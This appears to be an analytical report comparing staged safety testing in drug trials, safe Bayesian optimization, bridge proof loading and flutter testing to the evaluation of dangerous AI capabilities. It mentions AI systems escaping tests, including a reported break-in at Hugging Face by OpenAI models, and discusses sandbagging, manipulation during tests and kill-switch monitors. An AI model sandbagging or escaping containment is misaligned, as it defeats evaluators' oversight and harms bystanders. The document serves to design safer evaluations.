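The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) states that the first infusion began at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00, an average gap of 12 minutes. Symptoms appeared one to two hours after the infusions, so all six men had received the drug before the first was likely to show a reaction. By midnight all six needed intensive care. Day (2006), in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*, reports that each had multiorgan failure and some suffered permanent injury.

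The safety margin based on animal tests failed because monkeys respond differently to the drug. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, suggests that a subtle difference in the molecule the antibody targets may explain why the drug was so much more potent in humans. It also argues that a slight immune reaction in the monkeys should have prompted more caution. The Royal Statistical Society criticised the company's documents for repeatedly treating the absence of a meaningful effect as permission to go ahead.

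The schedule was a separate mistake. The plan required 14 days of observation before any increase in dose, but almost no delay between men receiving the same dose. Had the doctors waited after the first infusion, one man's reaction would have stopped the trial. They learned almost nothing more that they needed to know from the other five injuries. Waiting would also have added fairly little time. The Royal Statistical Society calculated that six pairs, each with one man on the drug and one on placebo, would need only five waiting periods.

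An expert group led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, made 22 recommendations. One was to give the first dose in similar trials to a single person, then wait long enough for reactions to develop before dosing anyone else (Pharmafile, *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*). The group also endorsed basing the starting dose on the smallest amount expected to have any biological effect (PharmaTimes, *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*).

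The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) extends the principle to every new dose level. One person normally receives the drug first, and researchers review the results before treating the rest of the group. How long they wait depends on how the drug behaves in the body and how uncertain its effects are. Dose increases should be smaller where toxicity rises steeply, and should account for how reliably doctors can detect problems before they become serious or irreversible.

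### Where AI tests differ

AI evaluators can copy the staggered schedule. If they launch hundreds of runs of a new model at once, they take the same kind of risk as the doctors at Northwick Park. They could instead start one run and read its logs before starting more. But this limits the damage only if the first failure is small. In a staggered drug trial, the first failure injures one person, who agreed to take part and whom the sponsor can insure. An AI system that escapes a test may harm people who never agreed to take part, as the break-in at Hugging Face did, and a failure at the danger threshold would by definition be large and irreversible.

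The limits doctors use are also far too loose for such a failure. Tighiouart and Rogatko note that trials accept a lower rate of severe reactions when those reactions threaten life. If crossing the threshold were 1,000 times as bad as stopping equally far below it, the formula for α would give a limit of about 0.1%. In the example with tolerated doses from 60 to 600, the next dose would then be 60.5, almost the same as holding the dose steady. The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to look for a maximum tolerated dose in healthy volunteers. Bystanders to an AI test resemble healthy volunteers more than cancer patients, because they have no illness the test might help cure.

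Dose escalation also works best when mild reactions come before severe ones. TGN1412 shows that severe reactions can come first in medicine, and Barnett and Thiergart objected to safety buffers because the same may be true in AI. The threshold also depends on who uses a system and with what tools, so a single scale of "dose" can mislead. Tighiouart and Rogatko found a similar problem in another cancer trial, where ignoring an important difference between patients led to many severe side effects.

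Unlike doctors, who have to give patients the real drug, AI evaluators can give a model a hard task inside a simulated network, which reduces the harm without making the task easier. They can often gain more information per unit of harm by strengthening containment than by choosing milder tasks, provided the simulation is realistic enough for the results to apply to real networks.

### Adaptive tests of language models

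Researchers already choose test questions for language models by information, mainly to make evaluation cheaper. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) selects each question by its Fisher information, which measures how much the answer should improve the estimate of the model's ability. In the simplest version this is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated chance of a correct answer. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) picks each question at random from the five most informative, to avoid relying too heavily on one type, and asks 30 to 500 in total. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) tries a similar method on an AI agent in everyday use, along with a version that estimates several abilities at once. It warns that the pass rate on the selected questions may differ from the rate on the full set.

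None of these selection rules has a term for harm. They may still reduce the total hazard by requiring fewer tests, since *Knowing When to Stop* cites a method that needs up to 90% fewer questions. On dangerous tasks, however, they would concentrate testing where the model succeeds about half the time. With 90% fewer tests, the total hazard would still rise if the remaining tests were, on average, more than ten times as hazardous as those in the full set.

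Dividing *p*(1 − *p*) by a penalty would be simple, but nobody has the accident rates needed to set the penalty. Adaptive methods also usually require advance estimates of each question's difficulty, which researchers derive from the results of earlier runs. *Knowing When to Stop* points out that such estimates may not exist for safety-critical tasks. They are least likely to exist for a system near the threshold, because it may be the first able to complete the tasks that matter most.

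## Expanding a known-safe region step by step

A developer can set a limit on harm, rather than weigh harm against the benefits of testing, and run only tests that can be shown to be safe from earlier results and stated assumptions. Each result may then make it possible to show that slightly more intensive tests are safe. Engineers use a method of this kind, called safe Bayesian optimization, to tune robots and medical devices. Ordinary Bayesian optimization looks for the best setting of a system when each trial takes a lot of time or money, using a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one. The safe version must also keep safety above a set minimum in every trial.

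*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm most later work builds on. One of the paper's applications was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a good setting helps the patient recover movement and a bad one is often painful.

Let *x* be the setting, such as the position of the electrodes, and let *f*(*x*) be how safe the system is at that setting. A setting is safe if *f*(*x*) is at least *h*, and its margin is *f*(*x*) − *h*. The engineer does not know *f*, but each trial gives a measurement of *f*(*x*) with some random noise. The engineer also needs at least one setting already known to be safe for the first trial.

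### The error band

A safe trial is evidence about other settings only if nearby settings are about equally safe. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves, expresses this assumption mathematically. The engineer chooses its kernel, a formula that sets how strongly the values at two settings are correlated, based on the distance between them. After some trials, the Gaussian process gives an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for the value at every setting.

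Suppose the engineer starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, then makes one noiseless measurement *y*. At a distance *d* from the tested setting, the estimate becomes *ky* and the standard deviation √(1 − *k*²), where *k* is the kernel. A common choice is *k* = exp(−*d*²/2*r*²), where *r*, the length scale, sets how quickly the curve can vary. The standard deviation is 0 at the tested setting, 0.47 half a length scale away, 0.80 one length scale away and 0.99 two length scales away, where the measurement has almost no influence. With noisy measurements, some uncertainty remains even at the tested setting, and repeated trials reduce it.

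The error band runs from μ − βσ to μ + βσ. The multiplier β has to be large enough that, with a high probability chosen by the engineer, the true curve lies inside the band at every setting and after every trial.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next test

SafeOpt needs one more number, *L*, which limits how much *f* can change per unit of distance between settings. Mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant. Write *l*(*x*) for the bottom of the band and *u*(*x*) for the top. SafeOpt certifies a new setting *x*′ if some setting *x* that it has already certified satisfies

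*l*(*x*) − *L* × |*x* − *x*′| ≥ *h*.

The rule uses two worst-case assumptions: the true value at *x* is as low as the band allows, and *f* falls as steeply as *L* allows from *x* to *x*′.

SafeOpt then chooses its next test from two kinds of certified setting. Expanders are settings where a good enough result would certify something new. To find them, SafeOpt replaces *l* with *u* in the rule and checks whether any uncertified setting would pass. Maximisers are settings that might still be the best, because the top of their band is at least as high as the bottom of every certified setting's band. SafeOpt tests the expander or maximiser with the widest band, updates the Gaussian process and repeats. It never widens a band, so the safe set cannot shrink.

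Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tested the certified setting with the highest *u*. On 100 random curves, the simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it neglected unpromising settings at the edge of the safe set, which it needed to test to expand the set. Both rules were very unlikely to make an unsafe test, whereas a standard algorithm without a safety rule made a number of unsafe tests. The spinal-cord application, which used data from 351 stimulations of injured rats, gave similar results.

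### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the setting is a single number and *L* is 2. A test at 1.0 shows a margin of at least 0.6. Since 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, the rule certifies every setting up to 1.3. A test at 1.3 then shows a margin of at least 0.35, which extends the certified range by 0.175, to 1.475. If the lower bound on the margin keeps falling at the same rate, the next steps are as follows.

| Test at | Margin is at least | Certified up to |
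|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 0.35 | 1.475 |
| 1.475 | 0.204 | 1.577 |
| 1.577 | 0.119 | 1.637 |

Each step is 58% as long as the one before, so no number of tests will take the developer past 1.72, where the lower bound reaches zero.

Now suppose the margin at 1.3 is exactly 0.35 and the true slope beyond 1.3 is 5. The margin reaches zero at 1.37, but the rule has certified 1.475, where the margin is −0.525. The certified test crosses the threshold because *L* was too low, even though both measurements were correct.

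A developer who assumed from the start that *L* was 5 would have stopped at 1.37, exactly at the limit. But if the slope had stayed gentle, the same developer would have needed six tests instead of two to certify 1.475. A cautious *L* slows testing, but an *L* that is too low can cause the accident the method is meant to prevent.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

SafeOpt guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, both that every test in the whole run is safe and that, after enough tests, the algorithm finds a setting within ε of the best one it can safely reach. The engineer chooses δ. This guarantee is much stricter than overdose control in cancer trials, which limits the chance of harm for each patient separately. Halving ε at least quadruples the number of tests needed for the guarantee to apply.

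The proof needs all of these assumptions:

- The starting set contains at least one setting, and every setting in it is safe.
- The number of possible settings is finite.
- *f* never changes faster than *L*, and the engineer knows *L*.
- *f* belongs to the family of functions that the kernel generates, and the engineer knows an upper bound, *B*, on its norm. The norm is a single number that is higher for functions that are larger or more jagged.
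- The noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and never exceeds a known size.
- *f* stays the same throughout.

Even then, the algorithm finds only the best reachable setting, because it cannot cross a stretch of unsafe settings to a safe region on the other side. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) adds that a poor starting set, combined with cautious exploration, can leave the algorithm stuck near where it began.

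### Separating expansion from optimization

The original SafeOpt uses a single function for both safety and performance. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, separated the two. Their algorithm, StageOpt, has one Gaussian process for performance, and each safety requirement has its own. In the first stage, StageOpt tests only expanders, until the error band at every expander is narrower than a chosen tolerance. In the second, it uses any standard method to search for the best performance inside the region it has certified.

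The stages can use different measurements. In a clinical trial, doctors could spend the first stage asking patients only whether a stimulus is comfortable, and measure its benefit later. When Sui and colleagues used StageOpt on patients with spinal cord injuries, it explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better treatment. The first stage may be more important for an AI developer near the danger threshold, who first needs to know which settings are safe.

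### Reaching separate safe regions

A robot can sometimes try a setting that nobody has shown to be safe, if a backup can take over before it crashes. In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) built an algorithm on this idea and tested it on a pendulum that a rotating arm has to keep upright.

GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the usual starting position. It then also varies the starting position, to learn the positions from which a known controller can keep the pendulum safe. Finally, it tries controllers from anywhere in the range, including uncertified ones, while monitoring the pendulum. If the pendulum reaches the edge of the region from which a backup controller can rescue it, GoSafe switches to the backup.

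In the experiments, the first stage took 20 trials and the second took 100. GoSafe cut short most of the trials in the third stage, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pendulum never fell. A method that tolerated failures found an equally good controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another.

GoSafe's safety depends on the pendulum moving smoothly enough for the monitor to detect danger in advance, and on the backup working from wherever it takes over.

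### How implementations lose the guarantee

The proofs require a β that few people have used in practice. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of replaced it with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. For example, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned a small drone with β = 2. They also dropped *L* and certified a setting whenever the bottom of its error band was above the limit. The drone had no failures, although the theory no longer guaranteed this.

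A valid choice, which Sui and colleagues used for StageOpt, is

β = *B* + *s*√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where *s* measures the size of the noise and γ is the most information that the tests so far could have provided about *f*. Since β is always larger than *B*, a function with a norm of 10 needs a band more than five times as wide as the one that β = 2 gives.

Fiedler and colleagues measured how much this matters by running the algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions, all with a norm of 10. In the table, performance means how far the algorithm got from the safety limit towards the function's true maximum.

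| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe test | The same, on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, *B* = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, *B* = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, *B* = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

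On the worst function, β = 2 led to an unsafe test in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. Setting β by the proper formula, but with a norm bound of 2.5, still led to unsafe tests in 1,338 runs, although δ was set at 1%. With the correct bound there were no unsafe tests, but nearly a third of runs never got started.

In practice, engineers rarely know a correct bound on the norm. Mathematicians can express the norm in many ways, and for common kernels it penalizes rapid variation, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a number for it from what an engineer is likely to know about a real system. Engineers can't find it by trial and error either, because the trials already have to be safe. Choosing a very high bound makes the algorithm more likely to get stuck, and without a way to estimate the norm, it is unclear what counts as very high.

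### Relying only on a slope limit

LoSBO, the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, does not use the norm for safety at all. After measuring *y* at setting *x*, it certifies *x*′ if

*y* − *E* − *L* × |*x* − *x*′| ≥ *h*,

where *E* is the largest possible measurement error. The proof is short. The true value at *x* is at least *y* − *E*, and between *x* and *x*′ it can fall by at most *L* times the distance. If *L* and *E* are right, every test is certain to be safe, and not just very likely to be.

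LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified settings to test, but no longer to determine which settings are safe. A poor statistical model therefore wastes tests without making them dangerous, so LoSBO can use β = 2 and explore more boldly than a correct version of SafeOpt. There is no proof that LoSBO will explore well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would fail to do so on some unusual functions, although they did not encounter any.

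LoSBO always had a valid slope limit in these experiments, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated *L* from the true function and added 10%. The zeros in the table therefore show that it works when *L* is right, but they don't show how badly it fails when *L* is too low, as in the example above.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests obtaining *L* from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the method to several safety requirements, each with its own slope limit and noise bound, and certifies a setting only if it passes all of them.

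### Work since 2025

Other researchers have kept the Gaussian process but tried to avoid guessing the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates it during the run from the norms of random functions that fit the measurements so far. The safety proof assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, which an engineer could hardly check from a few trials.

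In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) do not use the norm. They generate many random functions consistent with the data and draw the error band around all of them. The guarantee again assumes that the real function comes from the same distribution as the random ones, and it applies to each test separately. In their experiments, they allowed each test a 10% chance of being unsafe, so a run of 20 tests could include two unsafe ones on average without violating the guarantee. No unsafe tests occurred when they tuned a real pendulum.

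The algorithm in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) instead adjusts β, and so the width of the band, after each test, depending on whether the test was unsafe. This makes sense where an occasional violation is acceptable, but near the danger threshold the first violation might be catastrophic.

Practice has changed less than theory. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, reports that most applications still use a constant β, which often invalidates the guarantees but can still produce usefully cautious behaviour. According to the review, finding a valid slope limit is also not trivial.

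### What the method would look like for AI tests

For an AI system, the setting could be the computing budget for each run, the tools available, or the number of actions an agent may take without a person's approval. The starting set would contain settings at which the same model has already run without harm, such as a small budget in an isolated environment with a person approving each action.

The measurement has to be graded, because a test that shows only that nothing went wrong gives the developer no margin to divide by *L*. In cybersecurity, the margin could be the difference between the length of the longest attack task the model completes and the length at which experts think serious harm becomes possible.

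The slope limit, *L*, is the hardest part to determine. The time horizons that AISI measured on short cyber tasks, about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 with 50 million, imply an average increase of 57% per doubling of the budget. If the danger threshold were, for illustration, a horizon of 56 hours, a developer who used this average as *L* would certify budgets of up to about 420 million tokens. But if the slope beyond 50 million tokens were twice as steep on a logarithmic scale, the model would reach 56 hours at about 145 million. The average slope over a range cannot exceed the steepest slope within it, so measurements like these give only a lower limit on *L*. Engineers can sometimes get an upper limit from physics, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how capability depends on computing power or tools.

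Expanding the safe region is harder when several settings vary at once. SafeOpt and LoSBO check a grid of possible settings, which Fiedler and colleagues consider impractical beyond about three dimensions. With six settings at ten levels each, the grid has a million combinations. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of trials by assuming that a function is mostly a sum of the effects of single settings and small groups of settings. They tuned six settings of an electric motor this way without violating its hard safety limit. The assumption is riskier for AI agents, because a danger may appear only when an agent has several things at once, such as network access, stolen credentials and enough time to use them.

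GoSafe's backup controller also has a counterpart in AI testing, a monitor that cuts an agent off when it approaches the limit of what the developer has certified. Such a monitor could make some uncertified tests acceptable, but only if it detects the danger and acts before the harm becomes irreversible. For example, it would have had to stop OpenAI's models before they reached Hugging Face.

### Sudden jumps

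A slope limit rules out sudden jumps, but some changes to a test are all-or-nothing, such as giving an agent internet access. A developer can divide the change into parts, for example by allowing one website at a time, but a single site may cause the whole jump. Capability may also rise abruptly with a larger computing budget or further training.

The method that Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues published in 2026 can allow for jumps if the random functions it generates have them. They demonstrated this on a discontinuous function, where the error band covered the true curve and tightened around the tested points. But if the model allows a large jump between any two settings, a developer can certify only the settings already tested. To certify any others, the developer must assume something about where jumps occur or how large they can be.

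### A proxy in place of harm

Berkenkamp and colleagues set a minimum level of performance for their drone instead of measuring its stability directly. They reasoned that an unstable drone would typically perform much worse if they watched it for long enough. The guarantee applied to performance, so it protected the drone only to the extent that instability showed up as poor performance.

AI developers also have to use a proxy, because they cannot measure a catastrophe that has not happened. Capability tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, but certifying a setting requires an upper bound, since the safety margin is smallest when the model is most capable. If evaluators fail to bring out an ability, they overestimate the margin and the rule certifies too many settings as safe.

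Sandbagging has the same effect, and repeating the test does not help, because errors in one direction do not average out. LoSBO can allow for sandbagging with a larger *E*. If the model in the example could hide up to 0.4 of its effect on the margin, the margin at 1.0 would be at least 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the rule would certify settings only up to 1.1. But the developer would need to know the maximum a model could be hiding, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that no current evaluation can establish that.

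### A safe set that goes out of date

SafeOpt's certificates never expire because it assumes that *f* stays the same. For an AI system, *f* changes whenever the developer trains the model further. It can also change without any change to the model, for example if someone writes a better scaffold.

A developer could allow for this by assuming a limit on how much an update can reduce the margin at any setting, and subtracting that amount from every lower bound. In the example, if the limit is 0.2, the margin at 1.3 is now at least 0.15, and the certified region ends at 1.375 instead of 1.475. If the limit is 0.5, the region ends at 1.05 and the developer has to certify 1.3 again. Companies that update their models often would spend much of their testing recertifying settings, and this limit is as hard to know as *L*.

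## Proving a margin without finding the failure point

Using SafeOpt or its successors requires knowing how quickly safety can decline from one setting to the next. Engineers often manage without this knowledge by showing that an object can withstand more than it will face in use.

Engineers distinguish destructive tests from proof tests. A destructive test loads a specimen until it breaks, which measures its strength but leaves it unusable. This works for a batch of similar parts, because engineers can break a few and use the rest. A proof test takes the item that will go into service and loads it to a set level above the service load. If the item survives, engineers know that its strength exceeds that level, but not by how much.

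*Proof Load Testing of Deteriorated Steel Girder Bridges* describes proof tests of three bridges more than 60 years old, all of which held. Engineers moved two military tanks of about 54 tonnes each in steps towards the middle of the span while measuring stress and deflection. They interpreted small stresses that rose in proportion to the load as a sign of reserve strength.

### A model as a batch of specimens

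An AI model is a single item, but its developer can copy it exactly and restore it from a saved version, which makes it similar to a batch. Unlike steel bars from the same batch, which differ in strength, copies of a model have the same abilities, so what evaluators learn from one applies to all of them. Evaluators can train a copy to bring out hidden abilities, as Taylor and colleagues did, and then delete it.

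A saved copy restores only the model. It would not have undone the break-in at Hugging Face, and it can't recover stolen weights or make a public attack method secret again. A developer can therefore test to destruction when any damage stays inside the copy or a simulated environment. If the damage could spread further, the developer, like the owner of a single bridge, has to prove a margin without testing to destruction.

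### When a proof test pays

Suppose the strengths of a batch of parts follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the service load is 50. Without testing, 0.62% of the parts fail in service. A proof load of 60 breaks 2.3% of them. If the survivors never fail, the test is worthwhile only if a failure in the test is less than about 27% as bad as a failure in service (0.62 divided by 2.3). The average strength of the survivors is 101, so engineers learn little about where a typical part would break.

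| Proof load | Parts broken in the test | Test pays if a test failure costs less than this share of a service failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.62% | 100% |
| 55 | 1.2% | 51% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 27% |
| 70 | 6.7% | 9% |
| 80 | 15.9% | 4% |

A higher proof load leaves more room for wear and unexpected loads. A part that has survived a load of 60 can lose a sixth of its strength and still carry 50, and one that has survived 80 can lose three-eighths. But the higher the proof load, the less damage we can accept from a test failure.

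If failing in the test and failing in service are equally bad and both irreversible, the test is never worth running. Every part too weak for 50 is also too weak for 60, so the test breaks all the parts that would have failed in service, plus 1.7% that would have been fine. Lowering the proof load below 50 doesn't help, because the weak parts that survive the test still fail in service, and total failures stay at 0.62%. An owner who would rather scrap a part than accept a 0.62% chance of failure in service has even less reason to accept a 2.3% chance of failure in the test.

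Testing is more worthwhile if testers can see a failure coming and remove the load in time. At a proof load of 60, warnings that prevent more than 73% of breakages justify the test even when both failures are equally bad, as long as little is lost by withdrawing a part. Warnings that prevent 95% would reduce the breakage rate to 0.11%, less than a fifth of the failure rate without testing.

### Stop criteria in bridge tests

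Bridge engineers call these warnings stop criteria. They are limits on measurements such as crack width, strain or deflection, and the test ends when a measurement reaches its limit. *Flexure and Shear Stop Criteria for Proof Load Testing* (Zarate Garnica, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual single limit with three. A green light shows that the concrete has begun to crack, a yellow light is an intermediate warning, and a red light means that engineers must not add more load.

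Shear is the hardest failure to predict, because a diagonal crack can split the concrete with little warning. Existing criteria, such as a maximum crack width of 0.3 millimetres, do poorly for shear because they aren't based on a theory of how it develops. Zarate Garnica and colleagues derived two new indicators from different theories and checked them against laboratory specimens loaded to failure. The red light came on at an average of 44% to 88% of the failure load, depending on the indicator and the type of specimen. They estimated a 0% to 6.7% chance that a specimen would fail before the red light came on.

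These warnings are well above the 73% mark, if engineers can unload the bridge quickly enough. But a red light at 44% of the failure load ends a test with more than half the strength still unproven. Zarate Garnica and colleagues recommend using both indicators together, but both depend on the load and on how far the concrete has cracked or stretched, so they may sometimes miss the same failure. Nobody has yet validated the system on real bridges.

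Breaking specimens in the laboratory made it possible to identify the warning signs of failure. The equivalent for AI would be to let models succeed at dangerous tasks in simulation, learn which signs appear before they succeed, and watch for those signs in tests that could do real damage.

### Choosing the proof load

Faber, Val and Stewart, in *Proof load testing for bridge assessment and upgrading* (2000), calculated how heavy a proof load must be to confirm or raise a bridge's official load rating. If the bridge survives the load, engineers can rule out the lowest strengths it might have had, which raises its estimated reliability even though the bridge itself hasn't changed.

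Later work also accounts for the risk of the test itself. *A decision theoretic approach towards planning of proof load tests* (Kapoor, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) considers a hypothetical bridge 85 years into a 100-year design life. The test cost 0.1% of the price of the bridge, and a collapse cost the full price whether it happened during the test or afterwards. The total expected cost fell as the proof load rose to 1.2 times the reference value that engineers use for the heaviest traffic of the year. Beyond that, the added risk during the test exceeded the reduction in later risk. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that the best load would be higher if engineers knew less about the strength of the bridge, as is usually the case.

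This seems to contradict the result above, since a collapse costs the same in the test as in service. The results differ because the paper adds up the chance of collapse in each remaining year without allowing for an earlier collapse, so it can count a weak bridge's collapse several times in service but only once in the test. That would make sense if the owner kept rebuilding the bridge with the same weakness, but it does not carry over to an irreversible catastrophe, which can happen only once.

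Monitoring increased the value of the test. In the model, engineers measure the bridge's response to each load and apply a heavier one only if the response is as expected. The more precise of two monitoring systems was the better choice, although it cost twice as much. In *Decision analytic approach for the reclassification of concrete bridges*, Kapoor, Christensen and colleagues (2023) used proof loading to measure the elastic limit, the point beyond which a bridge no longer springs back fully. They found the information most valuable when a higher rating would bring large benefits and the required reliability was high.

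### Damage done by the test

A proof test can weaken the item that survives it. In the experiments that Zarate Garnica and colleagues analysed, slabs that had cracked in earlier tests were on average 89% as strong as undamaged slabs.

Evans and Wiederhorn (1973), in *Proof Testing of Ceramic Materials*, worked out what a test still guarantees when this happens. Ceramics and glass contain small cracks that grow slowly under load, at a speed

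*v* = *AK*ⁿ,

where *K* measures the stress at the tip of the crack, and *A* and *n* depend on the material and its surroundings. If a part survives the proof stress σₚ, even its worst crack is too small to break it at that stress. At a lower working stress σₐ, the crack needs time to grow to a dangerous size. For a given working stress, the shortest possible lifetime is therefore proportional to

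(σₚ/σₐ)ⁿ⁻².

For glass in water, *n* is about 15, so raising the proof stress by 10% multiplies the guaranteed lifetime by about 3.5, and doubling the proof stress multiplies it by about 8,000. Evans and Wiederhorn tested glass specimens at 1.35 times their later working stress, and all of them outlasted the predicted minimum lifetime.

Cracks grow during a slow test, so some parts that survive are weaker afterward. The guaranteed lifetime stays the same, because a part still intact at the full proof stress has withstood it with its cracks already enlarged. The survivors as a group are usually stronger than the original parts, because the test has removed the weakest.

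AI developers can avoid this kind of damage by discarding the tested copy and using the original. But they have no equivalent of the law of crack growth, so they cannot calculate how long a margin will last as users build better scaffolds.

### Flutter testing

Above a critical speed, an aircraft wing can begin to flutter, meaning that the airflow feeds its vibrations until they tear it apart. Engineers can't safely approach that speed without warning signs, so they fly at lower speeds, measure how quickly vibrations die away (the damping), and extrapolate to the speed at which the vibrations would stop dying away.

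Damping can be a poor guide to how close flutter is, because it may change little until just before flutter begins. In 1964, Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed combining the damping and frequencies of the two vibrations that produce flutter, usually a bending and a twisting of the wing, into a single flutter margin that reaches zero when flutter starts. *Application of Zimmerman Flutter-Margin Criterion to a Wind-Tunnel Model* (Bennett, 1982) found that this margin fell almost linearly as the pressure of the airflow rose, which made it much easier to extrapolate than damping.

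The method needs accurate measurements of both vibrations, and the damping of one is often hard to measure near flutter. A simplified margin uses only the frequencies, ω₁ and ω₂:

((ω₂² − ω₁²)/2)².

The simplified margin assumes that flutter starts when the two frequencies merge. At Mach 0.6 it agreed closely with the full version. At Mach 0.9 the wing fluttered while the frequencies were still apart, and the simplified margin would have overestimated the critical pressure by 30%. An engineer who had checked it only at Mach 0.6 would have had no reason to distrust it.

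*Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) compared five ways of predicting flutter speed on a case with a known answer. A NASA centre mounted a 1.5-foot test wing on an F-15 fighter and flew it at increasing speeds until the wing broke up at about 460 knots. Four of the methods extrapolated from the flight data alone. With data from flights below 350 knots, they gave scattered predictions and sometimes no valid prediction. One predicted a flutter speed of 2,867 feet per second for Mach 0.65, when the likely figure was 749. With data from faster flights, all four converged on the right answer.

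The damping showed no trend towards flutter until the wing was flying at nearly 350 knots, about three-quarters of the critical speed, so the engineers had to get fairly close to the danger before they could locate it from the data. The fifth method combined the data with a theoretical model of the wing to find the lowest flutter speed consistent with both. Its prediction was conservative from the start, but it did not become more accurate as the wing approached 460 knots. Lind suggests relying on this method at low speeds and on the others at high speeds, while still proceeding with extreme caution.

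AI developers have no theory equivalent to the wing model, so they would have to extrapolate from test results alone. As the wing example shows, such results may give little warning until the system is close to the threshold.

### An inability argument, step by step

The nearest AI equivalent of a proof test is an argument that a model fails at dangerous tasks even with more help than any user would have. Developers can make this argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an inability argument as an argument that a system lacks the capability to cause serious harm even if it tries.

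Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks. At the time, developers relied largely on inability to show that their models were safe. OpenAI could not use the argument for Astra, which has reached the Critical level, but the template shows clearly what a developer would have to prove:

1. Choose a risk scenario, consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps someone without technical skills to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Developers start with the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
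2. Replace the scenario with tasks that evaluators can score, such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a target system.
3. Set a danger score by finding out how well people at different skill levels do on the same tasks.
4. Decide how to run the tests. The model may work alone, work under human supervision or assist human volunteers.
5. Show that the model scored below the danger score, and that neither weak elicitation nor sandbagging explains the result.

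The argument covers only known kinds of attack. For new kinds, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. They acknowledge that the harm could come faster than the response, that a developer would have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and that monitoring may be too slow for open models.

They also considered it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could sandbag, an assumption that has aged badly.

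### What counts as load

In an inability argument, the load is the test intensity, meaning how much help evaluators give the model, and the model "survives" by failing the tasks. Goemans and colleagues' most demanding standard would require evaluators to keep improving the prompts, scaffold and training until further work brings little gain. They would accept less for scenarios with less skilled attackers.

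A developer can create a margin by giving the model more help during testing than attackers will have, or by setting the danger score lower than the level at which harm becomes possible. Goemans and colleagues use the lower score to cover help that evaluators can't match, such as a government that might train the model on a private database of software flaws. Engineers can measure the load in a bridge's proof test in tonnes, but nobody can say how much more help a private database provides than a public one. Without a common unit, a developer can't show that its margin is large enough.

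*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a much stronger example of an inability claim, that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". No proof test could support this claim, because surviving one load doesn't show that a system would survive a heavier one. A developer can at most claim that the model is safe with up to a stated amount of help.

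The harm from a failure during the test depends on the danger being tested. A model that solves a capture-the-flag exercise in an isolated environment does no harm. This is far below 27% of the harm from a real attack, so evaluators can apply a very heavy load. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers a harder case. Realistic tests of manipulation need human participants, so a model that is good at it manipulates real people during the test. Developers can reduce this risk with an indirect argument that the model lacks an ability manipulation requires, such as strategic planning. The worst case is a model that might escape and act on its own, because a failure during the test could be the catastrophe being tested for. By the calculation above, such a test is worthwhile only if containment or warnings prevent most of those failures.

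### Different kinds of stress

A bridge that withstands 60 tonnes at one point can also carry 50 tonnes there. It may still fail in shear if the test loaded it mainly in bending. Surviving a heavy load shows that a bridge can carry lighter loads of the same kind, but other kinds of load need their own tests.

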